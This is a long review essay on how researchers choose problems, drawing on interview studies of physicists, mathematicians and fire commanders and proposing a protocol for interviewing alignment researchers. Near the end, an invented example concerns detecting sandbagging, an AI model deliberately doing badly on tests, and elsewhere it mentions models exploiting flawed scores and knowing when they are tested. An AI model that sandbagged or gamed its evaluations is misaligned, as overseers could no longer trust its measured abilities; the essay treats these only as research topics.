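Verostek, Griston and colleagues (2022), in *Making expert processes visible*, stayed closer to the original method. They interviewed 11 theoretical physicists from five colleges and universities, each about a single recently completed project. The interviewer first asked the physicist to divide the project into about ten stages and typed these into a shared document, called a Task Diagram, where the physicist could correct mistakes immediately. The two then went back through the stages in more depth. The diagram served much the same purpose as the timeline in a critical decision interview.

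One question was "How did you know this project was doable and significant?" This is better than "Why did you choose it?" because it asks what the physicist's judgment was based on. But it also assumes that the physicist did know, and it names the two criteria. Someone who took on a project mainly because a student needed one would have to contradict the question to say so.

Verostek and colleagues coded five of the interviews in detail. They found 663 actions, 326 instances of "sensemaking" (moments when a physicist realised or worked something out) and 472 cues that prompted one or the other. On average, each physicist described about 200 actions and realisations, but mentioned a cue for only about half of them. The physicists may have forgotten the other cues, never consciously noticed them, or not been asked about them. One researcher did most of the coding, so the counts are rough.

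The team noticed that different theorists mentioned similar cues for going ahead with a project, such as being confident in their ability to do it, having students who were excited about the idea, and being able to do the work with a collaborator who lived far away. All three concern whether the project would get done, not its significance. They are easy to believe, because a physicist who wanted to impress an interviewer would probably have talked about the importance of the work.

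Verostek and colleagues report little else about the decision to go ahead. They had also noticed that the physicists often used assumptions and analogies, and they devoted the rest of the study to those.

### Where the theorists' ideas came from

Some of the findings about assumptions and analogies are relevant to problem choice. In nine of the 11 interviews, the physicist described getting an idea for a project by spotting an assumption that they could change. A cosmologist reading about a pattern in how galaxies rotate noticed that the explanation held only for spherical galaxies, so she set out to see what would happen without that assumption. A string theorist read a paper about wormholes that stayed still and asked whether a rotating one would have a larger or smaller opening.

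In six interviews, an analogy gave the physicist a new project or changed an existing one. One physicist had been struggling with an equation for a mechanical system and had put it aside. Later he opened a laser physics textbook for an unrelated project and found the same equation. He concluded that his system could be made into a laser, and he was confident because the existing theory of lasers would carry over. A postdoc still had to check that the terms they needed to ignore were small enough.

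Analogies also helped physicists judge whether a project was doable, though only three mentioned this. One astrophysicist starts with a simpler version of the problem to prove to herself and her group that they can handle the harder one. A biophysicist said she knew which method to use "the minute the question was given to me", because she had used it as a student. This sounds much like a fire commander recognising a familiar kind of fire.

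These cues are specific enough for a colleague to check. If a theorist says "this result depends on an assumption that I know how to drop", a colleague can check whether the result depends on that assumption and whether dropping it would change anything. But a typical physics paper depends on dozens of assumptions, most of which aren't worth a project. The string theorist, for example, could presumably have changed something else about the wormhole. Taste is largely the ability to pass over the assumptions that aren't worth pursuing, and a physicist describing a finished project has little reason to mention them.

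The 11 interviewees included the physicist who had the idea for the laser and the postdoc who worked on it, and both described that project. An easy way to check people's memories would be to ask two such people separately how the project started and see where their accounts differ.

### Asking mathematicians directly

In four pilot interviews for *Research mathematicians' practices in selecting mathematical problems*, Misfeldt and Johansen (2015) asked mathematicians how they start work on a problem. All four changed the subject to how they choose one. Misfeldt and Johansen were somewhat surprised by how important this choice was, and added a question about it. They interviewed 13 tenured pure mathematicians in total, all men. One called choosing a problem the hardest part of the work, and another said that the greatest art is to find the problems one can solve.

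A third interviewee said most mathematical problems are hopelessly difficult and many of the rest are dull, which leaves a "tiny slice" that is both interesting and within reach. Nearly all the interviewees said their new problems usually grew out of earlier work. One had used the same main tool since his PhD. Another said he could now tell much faster than twenty years ago whether he had any chance with a problem, and that he had "a much better feeling" for it.

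Mathematicians therefore seem to regard choosing problems as a skill that improves with experience. The interviews reveal much less about what the skill consists of. The question "How do you find a suitable mathematical problem to work on?" is general, and Ericsson and Simon would expect mathematicians to answer it with general theories.

Most of the mathematicians interviewed said that funding didn't really affect what they worked on. One began to say the same and then corrected himself: "As a matter of fact, I might just have done that." He had recently applied for a grant for a project with a slightly different angle from the one he would have chosen. He remembered this only when he thought of a particular case, and the others might have remembered something similar if the interviewer had taken them through their last application.

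All of the mathematicians interviewed mentioned the interests of other mathematicians. One had spent a lot of time on something and then found that nobody else cared about it, which "was not much fun". Another had put a line of research on hold after having trouble publishing a result, although he and his collaborator found it very interesting. So part of what makes a problem good to mathematicians is that their colleagues will think it is good. Knowing what colleagues will think is collective tacit knowledge, like the baker's sense of an acceptable loaf, and someone who has it may still be poor at judging which problems matter for any other purpose.

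More recently, Pei, Guo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 computer science faculty for 20 to 30 minutes each before building an AI system to evaluate research ideas. They asked the faculty about their students' ideas rather than their own. The resulting paper, *DeepInstructor*, reports that the faculty "spontaneously" mentioned novelty, significance and feasibility, but the interview question had given these three as examples of what to consider.

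The faculty also said they relied on rules of thumb about when methods fail, such as "Method X usually fails when data are sparse". Here too, the interviewers had supplied a very similar sentence as an example. But such rules are worth collecting even with some prompting, because they specify when they apply and other people can test them. Pei and colleagues then collected such judgments from 58,607 peer reviews. They tested their system mainly on whether it agreed with human reviewers, so the results don't show whether the ideas it favours succeed.

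### Do researchers compare options?

Fire commanders rarely compared options, but researchers have far more time. *Decisions and justifications when recounting social science research* (2025) provides some evidence on whether they use that time to compare options. In interviews, 20 education researchers described 418 decisions about their work, and they almost always reported considering only one option. They justified half of the decisions on practical grounds, a quarter on theoretical grounds and a quarter by their personal interests. They presented about a quarter of all the decisions as following familiar or typical practice.

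This looks a lot like recognition-primed decision-making without the time pressure. Another possible explanation is that people recounting a finished study describe what they did and leave out the options they rejected, especially if they rejected them months ago. The 418 decisions also cover research in general, and a researcher might use the usual questionnaire out of habit but think hard about which topic to study. Most of the mathematicians worked on several problems at once, so they regularly had more than one option.

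An interviewer could reduce the forgetting by asking how a scientist searched for a project instead of asking about the project itself. *Modeling when and how physics PhD students search for a research group* (2024) did this for a related choice, asking students to construct a timeline of the steps they took while looking for a group. Such a timeline leaves room for options that someone considered and dropped, unlike one that starts with the first experiment.

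### Ranking the same twelve problems

In *Selecting and assessing challenge problems*, Freeman, Leins and Bell (2019) studied scientists while they chose from the same set of options. The scientists were biologists, chemists, mathematicians and computer scientists in a large programme supported by DARPA, the US defence research agency. They proposed 24 problems for the programme to work on and discarded 12 that overlapped with others. Each scientist then ranked a top five from the remaining 12 and wrote a reason for each choice. Freeman, Leins and Bell report 38 participants, 36 of whom completed the ranking.

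They submitted 169 reasons. Two of the study's authors coded 20 of these and agreed on four categories, and one person coded the rest.

| Category | What the scientist mentioned | Reasons that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | The results would be significant, for example publishable or likely to win awards | 56 |
| Synergy | The work would build on existing tools, data or resources | 52 |
| Capability | The work would create a new tool or technique | 50 |
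| Speed | The programme could show success quickly | 22 |

The coders categorised only 112 of the 169 reasons, because the rest were blank or could not reasonably count as reasons. So even when a sponsor was about to spend a lot of money on the result, many scientists didn't explain their choices on a form, whereas an interviewer could have asked them again.

The counts also don't show what drove the rankings. A reason went into the "impact" category whether the scientist expected the impact to be high or low. The scientists knew the sponsor would use the rankings, which may have encouraged them to write about impact. Some may also have been defending problems they had proposed. Freeman and colleagues planned a better version, in which each scientist would rank the problems and also rate each one from 1 to 7 on all four dimensions. This form of policy capturing would show whether the scientists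 who wrote about impact preferred the problems they rated highest for it.

The sponsor chose six problems, including the top five from a quick count of the votes. A more careful scoring method ranked one of those five eighth out of 12, so the result depended somewhat on how the organisers counted the votes. Work on the problems had not yet started when the study came out. Freeman and colleagues intended to check later whether the chosen problems had delivered what the scientists expected, a kind of follow-up that the interview studies lack.

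### Successful projects and willing volunteers

Most of these interviews were about projects that worked. Price and colleagues asked for problems that the experts had solved. They argue that failed projects would contain fewer of the 29 decisions, or worse choices, rather than a different set of decisions, and they point out that almost all the successful projects included dead ends. This is a fair defence of the list, but a study of taste needs the failures. If physicists are just as confident, and their students just as excited, at the start of projects that fail, then confidence and excitement explain why people begin projects but don't help them pick good ones.

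Older work has the same bias. For *Analysis of the Actual Scientific Inquiries of Physicists I*, interviewers asked six well-known physicists where their research had begun, and let them choose the topic from their outstanding papers or projects. The interviewers then read related papers that the physicists recommended. This was a sensible way to check the facts, but a published paper usually gives the motivation that looks best once the results are known.

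The choice of interviewees also limits the studies. Price and colleagues found experts through their personal and professional networks, and Verostek and colleagues started with their own physics departments, then followed suggestions from their first interviewees. Most of the people Price and colleagues contacted agreed to take part, so refusals added little selection bias. But Price and colleagues say they were studying skilled professionals in general, not what sets the most exceptional ones apart. Neither team asked colleagues who was particularly good at choosing problems, or compared good choosers with poor ones. The interviews can therefore show what competent scientists have in common, but not how the best of them differ, which is what someone trying to learn research taste wants to know.

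None of the interview studies connects the cues scientists noticed to how their projects turned out. To do that, a team would need to record what scientists noticed about possible projects before they started, include the projects they turned down, and wait several years for the results. Rejected projects are difficult to assess because usually nobody finds out how they would have gone. Sometimes another group does the work anyway, and its results would give at least a rough idea of whether the scientist was right to turn it down.

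## Is choosing alignment problems a skill that interviews could uncover?

An interview can uncover a skill only if the person has it. Fire commanders and neonatal nurses see many cases and soon learn how each turned out, so the cues they describe are probably related to real features of fires and infections. An alignment researcher may feel just as sure about a project after learning from far fewer cases.

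### When an intuition deserves trust

Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman expected to disagree when they wrote the best-known account of when to trust an expert's intuition. Klein, who led the fire commander study, had spent much of his career studying experts whose intuitions work. Kahneman, a psychologist, had mostly studied intuitions that fail, including his own. In the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. The training school's results showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but he went on feeling just as sure.

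In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) ended up agreeing on most points. They treat intuition as recognition, in which a cue brings to mind something the expert has stored in memory. Intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to contain cues that predict what will happen, and the expert has had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

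A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they get better at spotting favourable bets. Stock prices fail the first condition, because any public information that predicted a price would already have changed it. Long-range political forecasts seem to fail it too. In a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, experts made such forecasts no better than untrained newspaper readers did.

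Kahneman and Klein therefore expect that studying how professionals think will reveal useful cues more often in firefighting or nursing than in stock trading. An interviewer could compile a table of the cues a trader uses, and two coders could agree on nearly all of it, even if none of those cues predicted prices.

The expert's confidence is not much help, because it often depends on how well the evidence fits together, and weak evidence can fit together very well. Long experience isn't enough either. Baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn which players would succeed, but they gave too much weight to players' looks.

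Feedback can also mislead people. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and his hunches kept coming true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was infecting them himself.

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) attributed researchers' disagreement about experts to differences between the fields they studied. Researchers with a low opinion of experts had mostly studied people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who were impressed had studied fields like physics. His review found real expertise in livestock judges, test pilots, physicists and mathematicians, among others, but poor performance in stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report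 a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise develops only under certain conditions.

The comparison with physicists and mathematicians is encouraging for alignment researchers. But nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, because they were good at some parts of their jobs and bad at others. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging unpaid invoices but much worse at judging signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal. A physicist who is excellent at solving problems may therefore be no better than average at choosing them.

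### What alignment researchers mean by taste

*TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) defines research taste as the intuitions and good judgment that guide a researcher's decisions throughout a project. It associates the idea with Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, who both work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. In Nanda's 2025 account, choosing a problem is the most visible part of taste, but taste also includes telling an interesting anomaly from noise, designing experiments that distinguish between explanations, and seeing which findings are worth sharing.

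Nanda divides taste into gut feeling, technical understanding of the field, a sense of which questions matter, and enough conviction to keep going. Researchers could probably put most of their technical understanding into words, so an interviewer would most want to explore the gut feeling. For Nanda, it includes excitement at unexpected structure in a result, and boredom or a wish to look away when things get messy. A well-designed experiment feels clean to him, but when an experiment is poorly designed, he can think of many other explanations for the result. A colleague could check that last cue by trying to list those explanations.

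He doesn't think taste is mystical or innate, though talent helps. He compares learning it to training a neural network on very little data. A researcher may find out within days, or even minutes, whether an experiment was a good idea, but it can take months to find out about a project and years about a change of direction. He therefore expects judgment about large choices to develop slowly, and warns that people usually become convinced of their ideas well before their intuitions are reliable.

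To learn faster, he suggests writing down predictions and reviewing them, and guessing what a mentor will say before asking. This is good advice for a beginner, whose mentor knows more. But guessing a mentor's answers teaches the student to predict the mentor, and if the mentor has had little feedback on large choices, the student may pick up the mentor's mistakes more quickly.

### Choosing the next experiment

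Small choices, such as which experiment to run next, meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition fairly well. A researcher who runs three experiments a week for 40 weeks sees 120 results a year, most of them soon after choosing the experiment.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured skill at such choices by scoring their results. They set eight tasks typical of AI development, in areas such as selecting training data and protecting models against adversarial prompts. The participant, a person or an AI model, proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, which limited the effect of programming ability on the score. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used to train AI models.

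Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. They then compared how much chip time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's chip hours ÷ model's chip hours

If the expert took 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it chose experiments more efficiently than the best expert. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

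The study also gives some evidence that this environment is regular. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Guessing that each score would equal the previous one gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale. Repeating identical experiments showed that random variation alone would cause an error of at least 0.21. Up to about two thirds of the simple guess's error is therefore predictable in principle, and models have already eliminated half of that predictable part.

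On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scores and the scoring method. The multipliers of the two models they tested fell to roughly half their usual values or a little less. Kahneman and Klein would expect this when feedback gets worse, but with only four tasks the drop could be chance.

They noticed in the logs that the strongest human participants first measured how much the results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment in this way. Humans also usually changed one thing at a time. An interviewer could probably have uncovered both habits too.

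The tasks mostly rewarded sensible use of known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn found no components new to the literature in a sample of 540 final submissions by models, or in the human submissions. More importantly, they gave every participant the problem, so the results don't show who would have chosen a good problem.

### Choosing an agenda

A research agenda is a line of related projects that may last for years. Someone who changes agenda every two years will have tried five in a decade, and may still be unsure how some of them turned out. AI models also change in the meantime, so a cue that was useful in 2023 may be useless in 2026, whereas smoke behaves much as it did in 1985.

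Judging an agenda involves at least two questions, whether its methods work and whether it will make advanced AI safer. Researchers can often answer the first within a year or two, but the answer to the second may depend on systems that nobody has built yet. A researcher could plausibly have real skill at judging what is feasible and very little at judging what matters. They might not notice the difference, because they can feel equally confident in both judgments.

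The earliest feedback may also be the wrong kind, because praise and funding usually come well before any evidence that the work was useful. A senior researcher who backs an agenda may attract students and money to it. The resulting papers then seem to confirm the researcher's judgment, much as the physician's patients seemed to confirm his hunches. This is only an analogy, and someone would need to compare agendas with similar support to see how much of their success this effect explains.

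A more hopeful view is that choosing an agenda involves many smaller choices with decent feedback, because researchers run early experiments and change course. They can also learn from other people's projects. Kahneman and Klein point out that experienced fire commanders have probably imagined many more fires than they have fought, through years of thinking and talking about them. Researchers also think and talk about projects they haven't worked on, although they hear more about the ones that succeeded.

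This seems right for judging feasibility, but it helps much less with judging importance, because studying a hundred old projects teaches little if nobody knows which of them made AI safer.

When cues are weak, a formula can do better than the person it imitates. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians judged from test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg used a form of policy capturing, fitting a formula to each clinician's judgments. The formulas almost always beat the clinicians on new cases because they were more consistent. A formula fitted to an alignment researcher's choices could also be more consistent than the researcher. But Goldberg had the patients' actual diagnoses to check against. Without a similar check for research projects, nobody could tell whether the formula was choosing better ones.

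### Recognition or comparison

Even if choosing problems is a real skill, it may not be recognition, which the fire commander model describes. Recognition was much less dominant among the commanders of large forest fires. Taynor, Klein and Thordsen (1990), in *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting*, followed 17 of these commanders, who had a median of 24 years' experience, while some 4,000 people fought a group of fires that burned more than 25,000 acres. Two observers lived with the teams for eight days, and one interviewed commanders again three and five months later. They collected 110 decision points.

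Taynor and colleagues separated functional decisions, which fell within a commander's own job, from organisational ones, which depended on other people's goals and reactions. Closing a road because the fire might overrun it was functional. Dividing the fires between teams was organisational because it would affect the fires' national priority and therefore the area commander's chances of getting scarce crews. For each decision, the researchers coded separately how the commander had understood the situation and how he had chosen what to do.

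| | Functional decisions (79) | Organisational decisions (31) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation without weighing rival interpretations | 68% | 68% |
| Acted automatically, without considering options | 49% | 26% |
| Compared options | 38% | 61% |

In most organisational decisions, commanders compared options, though they usually recognised the situation first. These figures somewhat overstate how analytical the commanders were, because the coders counted a decision as a comparison if the commander compared options at any stage, even if recognition had also played a part.

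Taynor and colleagues suggest that the commanders compared options more in organisational decisions because they had less practice with these than with fires. An earlier study had found that inexperienced fire commanders deliberate over options more than experienced ones do. Another explanation is that even skilled people need to compare options in organisational decisions, which often allow time for it and require several people to accept the result. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. If the reason is lack of practice, alignment researchers should compare projects less as they gain experience, but if it is the kind of decision, even the best researchers will go on comparing them.

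Choosing a research problem takes days or weeks and depends on what colleagues are doing and what they will support. A researcher might recognise in seconds that an odd result is another case of a model exploiting a flawed score, then spend a month deciding whether to work on it. Taynor and colleagues mention a 1967 study that found a similar pattern in people choosing jobs. The job seekers recognised a favourite early, then compared it with the alternatives to find weaknesses they could fix.

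This is fairly good news for interviewers, since people can describe a slow comparison better than a quick recognition. But the quick recognition at the start may matter more, because it determines which problems the researcher considers.

### Do researchers agree about good proposals?

Kahneman and Klein accept colleagues' opinions as a sign of expertise if the colleagues agree and there is evidence that their agreement reflects real success. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the first condition, agreement, in AI safety, the field that includes alignment. The AI company Anthropic and its fellowship programme published the study in August. It mainly aimed to find out whether AI models can judge research proposals, but the results for people are at least as interesting.

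The team started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for the fellowship. They had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, work out questions that might have led to those proposals, and they added some questions of their own. The model then wrote new proposals, and after several rounds of selection the team kept 135, three for each of 45 questions.

Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals. Four people read each set of three, gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two people in the other pair.

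Researchers agreed 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterwards, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose only when researchers said they were strongly confident, from 59% to 68%, and these judgments made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. In Baig and colleagues' study, confidence was therefore some indication of whether others would agree, but not of whether anyone was right.

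For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals on which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, because one appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. Many of the 92 remaining pairs combined proposals written for different questions. They estimate that experienced researchers would agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time.

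The team estimated this figure from scores that other researchers had already given, leaving out ties, and nobody took the test itself. They think the figure is slightly too low, because people use a five-point scale in different ways. It could also be a little too high, because they justified the filters partly by showing that the filters raised agreement in the same data. The figure describes agreement on clear cases, not on a typical pair of proposals.

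The best AI model in the study, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the preferred answers 60% of the time. The models that also saw examples of the researchers' earlier judgments often relied on crude rules in their explanations, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used an AI model to sort the disagreements by cause.

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
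|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique will work or how future AIs will behave | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One person misread the proposal | 17% |
| One person did not know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how well the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

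Over a quarter of the disagreements came from misreading or from unclear text or questions, which have little to do with taste. An interviewer could probably learn more from the two largest causes. A researcher who expects a technique to fail on larger models can say so, and someone can often test that prediction. Policy capturing could estimate how much weight each researcher gives to importance and feasibility. Beliefs about how future AIs will behave are much harder to test, and an interview could record disagreements about them but not settle them.

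Agreement of 53% looks like strong evidence against a shared skill, but the test was hard. The proposals had already been through many rounds of selection, so they may have been close in quality, and researchers would surely agree more when comparing a good idea with a hopeless one. The researchers also had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, according to a reader's comment on *TASTE*, and some were judging work outside their specialities. None of the ten had enough experience to meet the usual thresholds for an expert, and more experienced researchers might agree more.

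The study also did not test how researchers choose their own problems. Participants judged proposals that someone else had written, so they did not have to find a problem or spend the next six months on it. Nobody carried out the proposals to see whether the preferred ones led to better research.

Jaffe and Sherburn scored performance by the outcome of the experiments, whereas Baig and colleagues used other researchers' opinions. A model with better judgment than those researchers would have lost marks whenever it disagreed with them, so these studies don't show that AI models are better than people at small choices and worse at large ones.

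### Citations and journal decisions as a measure

Mahajan and colleagues gave AI models summaries of papers and asked which ones would gather citations faster. The models did badly, but the team suspects that citations are a flawed measure of taste. Citations are a convenient substitute for outcomes because they are public and easy to count, but this suspicion seems right. A paper in a crowded area can collect citations quickly because many people need something to cite, and a warning that an approach won't work may collect few because people stop working on it.

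Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, tested AI models on short descriptions of management research at four levels of quality. Eleven leading models barely beat chance. Models the team trained on academic journals' past publication decisions did better than both the leading models and human experts.

Some cues must therefore predict what management journals accept, even if experts can't readily name or use them. Similar cues probably predict what colleagues admire and funders support in alignment research, and researchers learn much sooner whether their work is admired or funded than whether it makes AI safer. An interviewer who picks the most respected researchers may therefore uncover a real skill at choosing work that other researchers will respect.

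## How would one interview an alignment researcher about choosing a problem?

Nobody appears to have published a critical decision study of alignment researchers. Other surveys and interviews of them exist, and two of the interviews come close enough to such a study to show what a proper one would need to add.

### Existing surveys and interviews

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, who rated statements on five-point scales and predicted how the rest of the community would answer. The researchers were most excited about interpretability and about evaluations, which test what AI models can do or tend to do, and least excited about theoretical work. They predicted this ranking accurately but misjudged the community's views on other questions, such as how soon human-level AI will arrive.

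These questions were about whole research directions, not projects the respondent had chosen. But the accurate predictions set a useful minimum standard. Any colleague could guess that a researcher prefers interpretability to theory, so a reader should learn more than that from a record of the researcher's taste.

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, mainly about whether studies of people belong in their field. They asked about the choice of methods rather than problems. Technical researchers tended to value studies of people less than others did, so recruiting them for interviews about their research taste may be difficult.

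Two larger sets of interviews, which ran 40 to 60 minutes per interview, also had other purposes. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked whether AI will take over AI research. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* uses 2022 interviews with 97 AI researchers, in which the interviewer presented and discussed arguments about the risks of AI.

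Researchers have also written a good deal about their own habits. The *Research Taste* page on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, lists 30 pieces. Most seem to be advice or personal reflection, but one is a research journal that Thomas Kwa published in 2023. A journal is valuable here because its entries don't depend on what the author remembers later.

### Two interviews about real projects

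The closest existing interviews both date from 2024. In one, *How I select alignment research projects*, two researchers question Ethan Perez, who works on alignment at Anthropic. Perez says he sometimes starts from a problem and sometimes from a technique that seems to be working. For some projects, he thinks about the theory of impact only while the work is under way. He once woke up with an idea for a question that might reveal whether a model knows it is being tested. He tried it on some models, saw something interesting and went ahead. He knew that other people cared about the topic, but he hadn't ranked it against other topics.

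Perez also says it is a warning sign if an experiment takes more than a day to run or if the first one needs a month of preparation. A colleague could check these rules against Perez's projects. But Perez gave them in answer to a general question about red flags, so they may partly be his theory of how he chooses problems.

His account of one project is more revealing. He had asked a contractor to write test questions for AI models, and each round took about a week. He says, "I can't remember what happened, but I just had this strong sense" that a language model could write them instead. He told his collaborators on a Friday and had working tests by the end of the weekend.

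A critical decision interviewer would have stopped Perez there and asked what he had been looking at that week, ideally with Friday's messages on the screen. Instead, Perez went on to describe another project.

One reader commented that they would not hold Perez up as an example of someone who chooses good projects, and that his method sounded like a recipe for mediocre ones. Perez replied that people who don't like his research should ignore his advice on choosing projects. An interviewer who uses nominations to find people with good taste should therefore ask researchers from more than one camp.

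In the other interview, *How to do conceptual research*, Chi Nguyen takes the researcher Caspar Oesterheld through four cases and separates what happened in each from his reflections on it. One case is the origin of "surrogate goals", an idea about how AI systems might bargain less destructively. Over two years, Oesterheld had done the equivalent of six months' full-time work on bargaining. The idea came during a conversation that went over familiar arguments, when he wondered whether one of the usual moves could be made less bad for the other side.

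Nguyen's structure is very good, but all four cases turned out to be productive, and some were old. The oldest is Oesterheld's decision to work on AI, which he made at 15, about 14 years earlier. He writes that he doesn't remember why he chose AI over global warming, and guesses that it was because fewer people were working on AI or because it suited him better. Labeling this as a guess helps, because those are the standard reasons in his community and many people would have reported them as memories.

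### Which projects to ask about

A better study would ask each researcher about three projects: the last one they started, the last one they dropped after at least two weeks' work, and the last one they seriously considered and declined. Asking for the most recent of each gives researchers less chance to pick a favourite story.

Comparing the three cases also helps the interviewer interpret each one. Suppose a researcher says she started a project because her students were excited about it. If they were just as excited about the one she declined, their excitement can't explain why she started one and not the other.

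Declined projects are the hardest to find because they leave few records. Perez often writes a two-page document describing a problem, a possible solution and some experiments, and sends it to colleagues for comments. A folder of such documents is nearly a dated list of the projects someone considered. If a researcher doesn't write them, the interviewer could ask collaborators which projects they have recently suggested to the researcher.

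Dropping a project often means choosing something else. Perez warns that a project can take up a lot of time while making some progress, but too slowly. He finds it easier to leave one when he has a more exciting alternative in mind. The interviewer therefore needs to ask what else the researcher could have worked on that week, as well as what was going wrong.

### Notes and messages

Before the interview, the researcher collects messages, experiment logs, calendar entries and draft proposals from around the time of each decision, and removes anything confidential. The interviewer uses them to prepare a rough timeline.

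The researcher should still tell the story once without the notes, because seeing them first would shape the account. The interviewer and researcher then build the timeline together, marking whether each entry comes from a document, a memory or a guess. A shared document works well for this, as Verostek and colleagues found with their physicists.

A researcher writes a proposal partly to persuade colleagues, so it may give the most presentable reason for choosing the problem. A hasty message to a friend is better evidence because it is more likely to mention what actually caught the researcher's attention.

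### Questions that leave out impact

Hoffman provides a simple form for the next stage, with columns for the timeline entry, the question and the answer. The questions could be these:

| What the interviewer wants | Question |
|---|---|
| Cue | What were you looking at when you wrote this message? |
| Expectation | What had you thought you would see? |
| Resemblance | Did this remind you of an earlier project, yours or anyone else's? |
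| Action | What did you do next that day? |
| Alternatives | What else could you have worked on that week? |
| Turning point | What would have made you decide the other way? |
| Failure of the cue | When did you last see a sign like this and turn out to be wrong? |

None of the interview questions mentions impact or importance. Alignment researchers often have to explain how their work will help, so asking about impact would mostly elicit prepared answers.

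If researchers bring up impact themselves, the interviewer writes it down and asks what prompted the thought. The prompt may be a colleague's comment. For example, colleagues sometimes respond to Perez's proposals by saying that even complete success wouldn't matter much. The interviewer adds such a comment to the timeline as an event in the case.

If the interviewer leaves out the question, a researcher who did think hard about impact may not mention it. The dated notes would reveal some of these omissions.

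The researcher can only guess at an answer to the question about the turning point, as with any "what if" question. The final question probably matters most, because experts rarely volunteer the times when a reliable sign misled them, and a list of cues without those cases makes judgment look more dependable than it is.

### An invented example

The following interview is invented. A researcher called Dana has spent three weeks trying to detect sandbagging, which is when an AI model deliberately does badly on a test. She trained a classifier to tell sandbagged answers from honest ones.

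The interviewer shows the researcher a message she sent: "96% first try, too easy." He asks what she was looking at. "Just that number," she says. "Nothing I build works first time, so I didn't go on to the bigger model. I opened the transcripts, and all the sandbagging prompts were longer." When she made the prompts the same length, accuracy fell to 61%.

He asks whether this reminded her of anything. "My first project. We thought we were detecting sarcasm, but we were detecting exclamation marks." He asks what would have kept her going. "Eighty per cent, maybe. Or the same 61 on a second model, because then at least it's something real." She dropped the project that Thursday. Finally, he asks when a result last looked too easy and turned out to be right. "Last year. I spent two weeks looking for the bug and there wasn't one."

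The first two rows of this cue table come from that conversation, and the others come from the projects she declined and started, which are also invented.

| Cue | Inference | Action | A case where the cue misled her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% accuracy at the first attempt | The classifier is detecting something easier than sandbagging | Read the transcripts before trying a bigger model | Last year, a result like this was genuine, and she lost two weeks |
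| Accuracy falls to 61% with prompts of equal length | Most of the effect came from length | Dropped the project two days later | None recalled |
| A colleague proposing a project can't say what the first experiment would be | The idea isn't ready | Declined to join | Another colleague's vague idea became a good paper within months |
| A model's odd answer survives five rewordings of the question | The model really does behave this way | Cleared her week to follow it up | An earlier oddity survived rewording but vanished in the next version of the model |

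The analyst supplied the inference in the second row. Dana never stated it, so she should check it before anyone relies on the table. "None recalled" is weak evidence that the cue is reliable, because people seldom learn how a project they dropped would have turned out.

Someone who reads the table can predict Dana's choices. For example, she will probably want to check a striking new result rather than scale it up. If she repeatedly does the opposite, the table is wrong or incomplete.

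### Testing whether the record is worth having

A cue table can be specific and plausible but still useless. One way to test its usefulness is to ask other people to predict the researcher's later choices with and without it.

After the analyst has finished the table, the researcher reads ten new pairs of short project proposals and picks the project in each pair they would rather spend the next three months on. The researcher then writes an impact justification, about as long as the table, for the three projects discussed in the interview. Writing it last keeps it from influencing the choices.

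The readers are alignment researchers unfamiliar with this person's work, and the organisers randomly assign them to three groups. The first group receives nothing, the second receives the impact justification, and the third receives the cue table. Each reader then predicts the ten choices.

Both proposals in a pair should come from the same research direction. Otherwise, readers could score well just by knowing what the field likes, as Berg and colleagues' respondents did. Within a direction, readers with no information should score close to chance, since Baig and colleagues found that AI safety researchers agreed about pairs of proposals only 53% of the time.

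These choices are still somewhat artificial, because researchers give up nothing by picking a proposal and someone else has already found the problem. The organisers could also record which real projects each researcher takes on over the following year, but this would give too few choices to replace the pairs.

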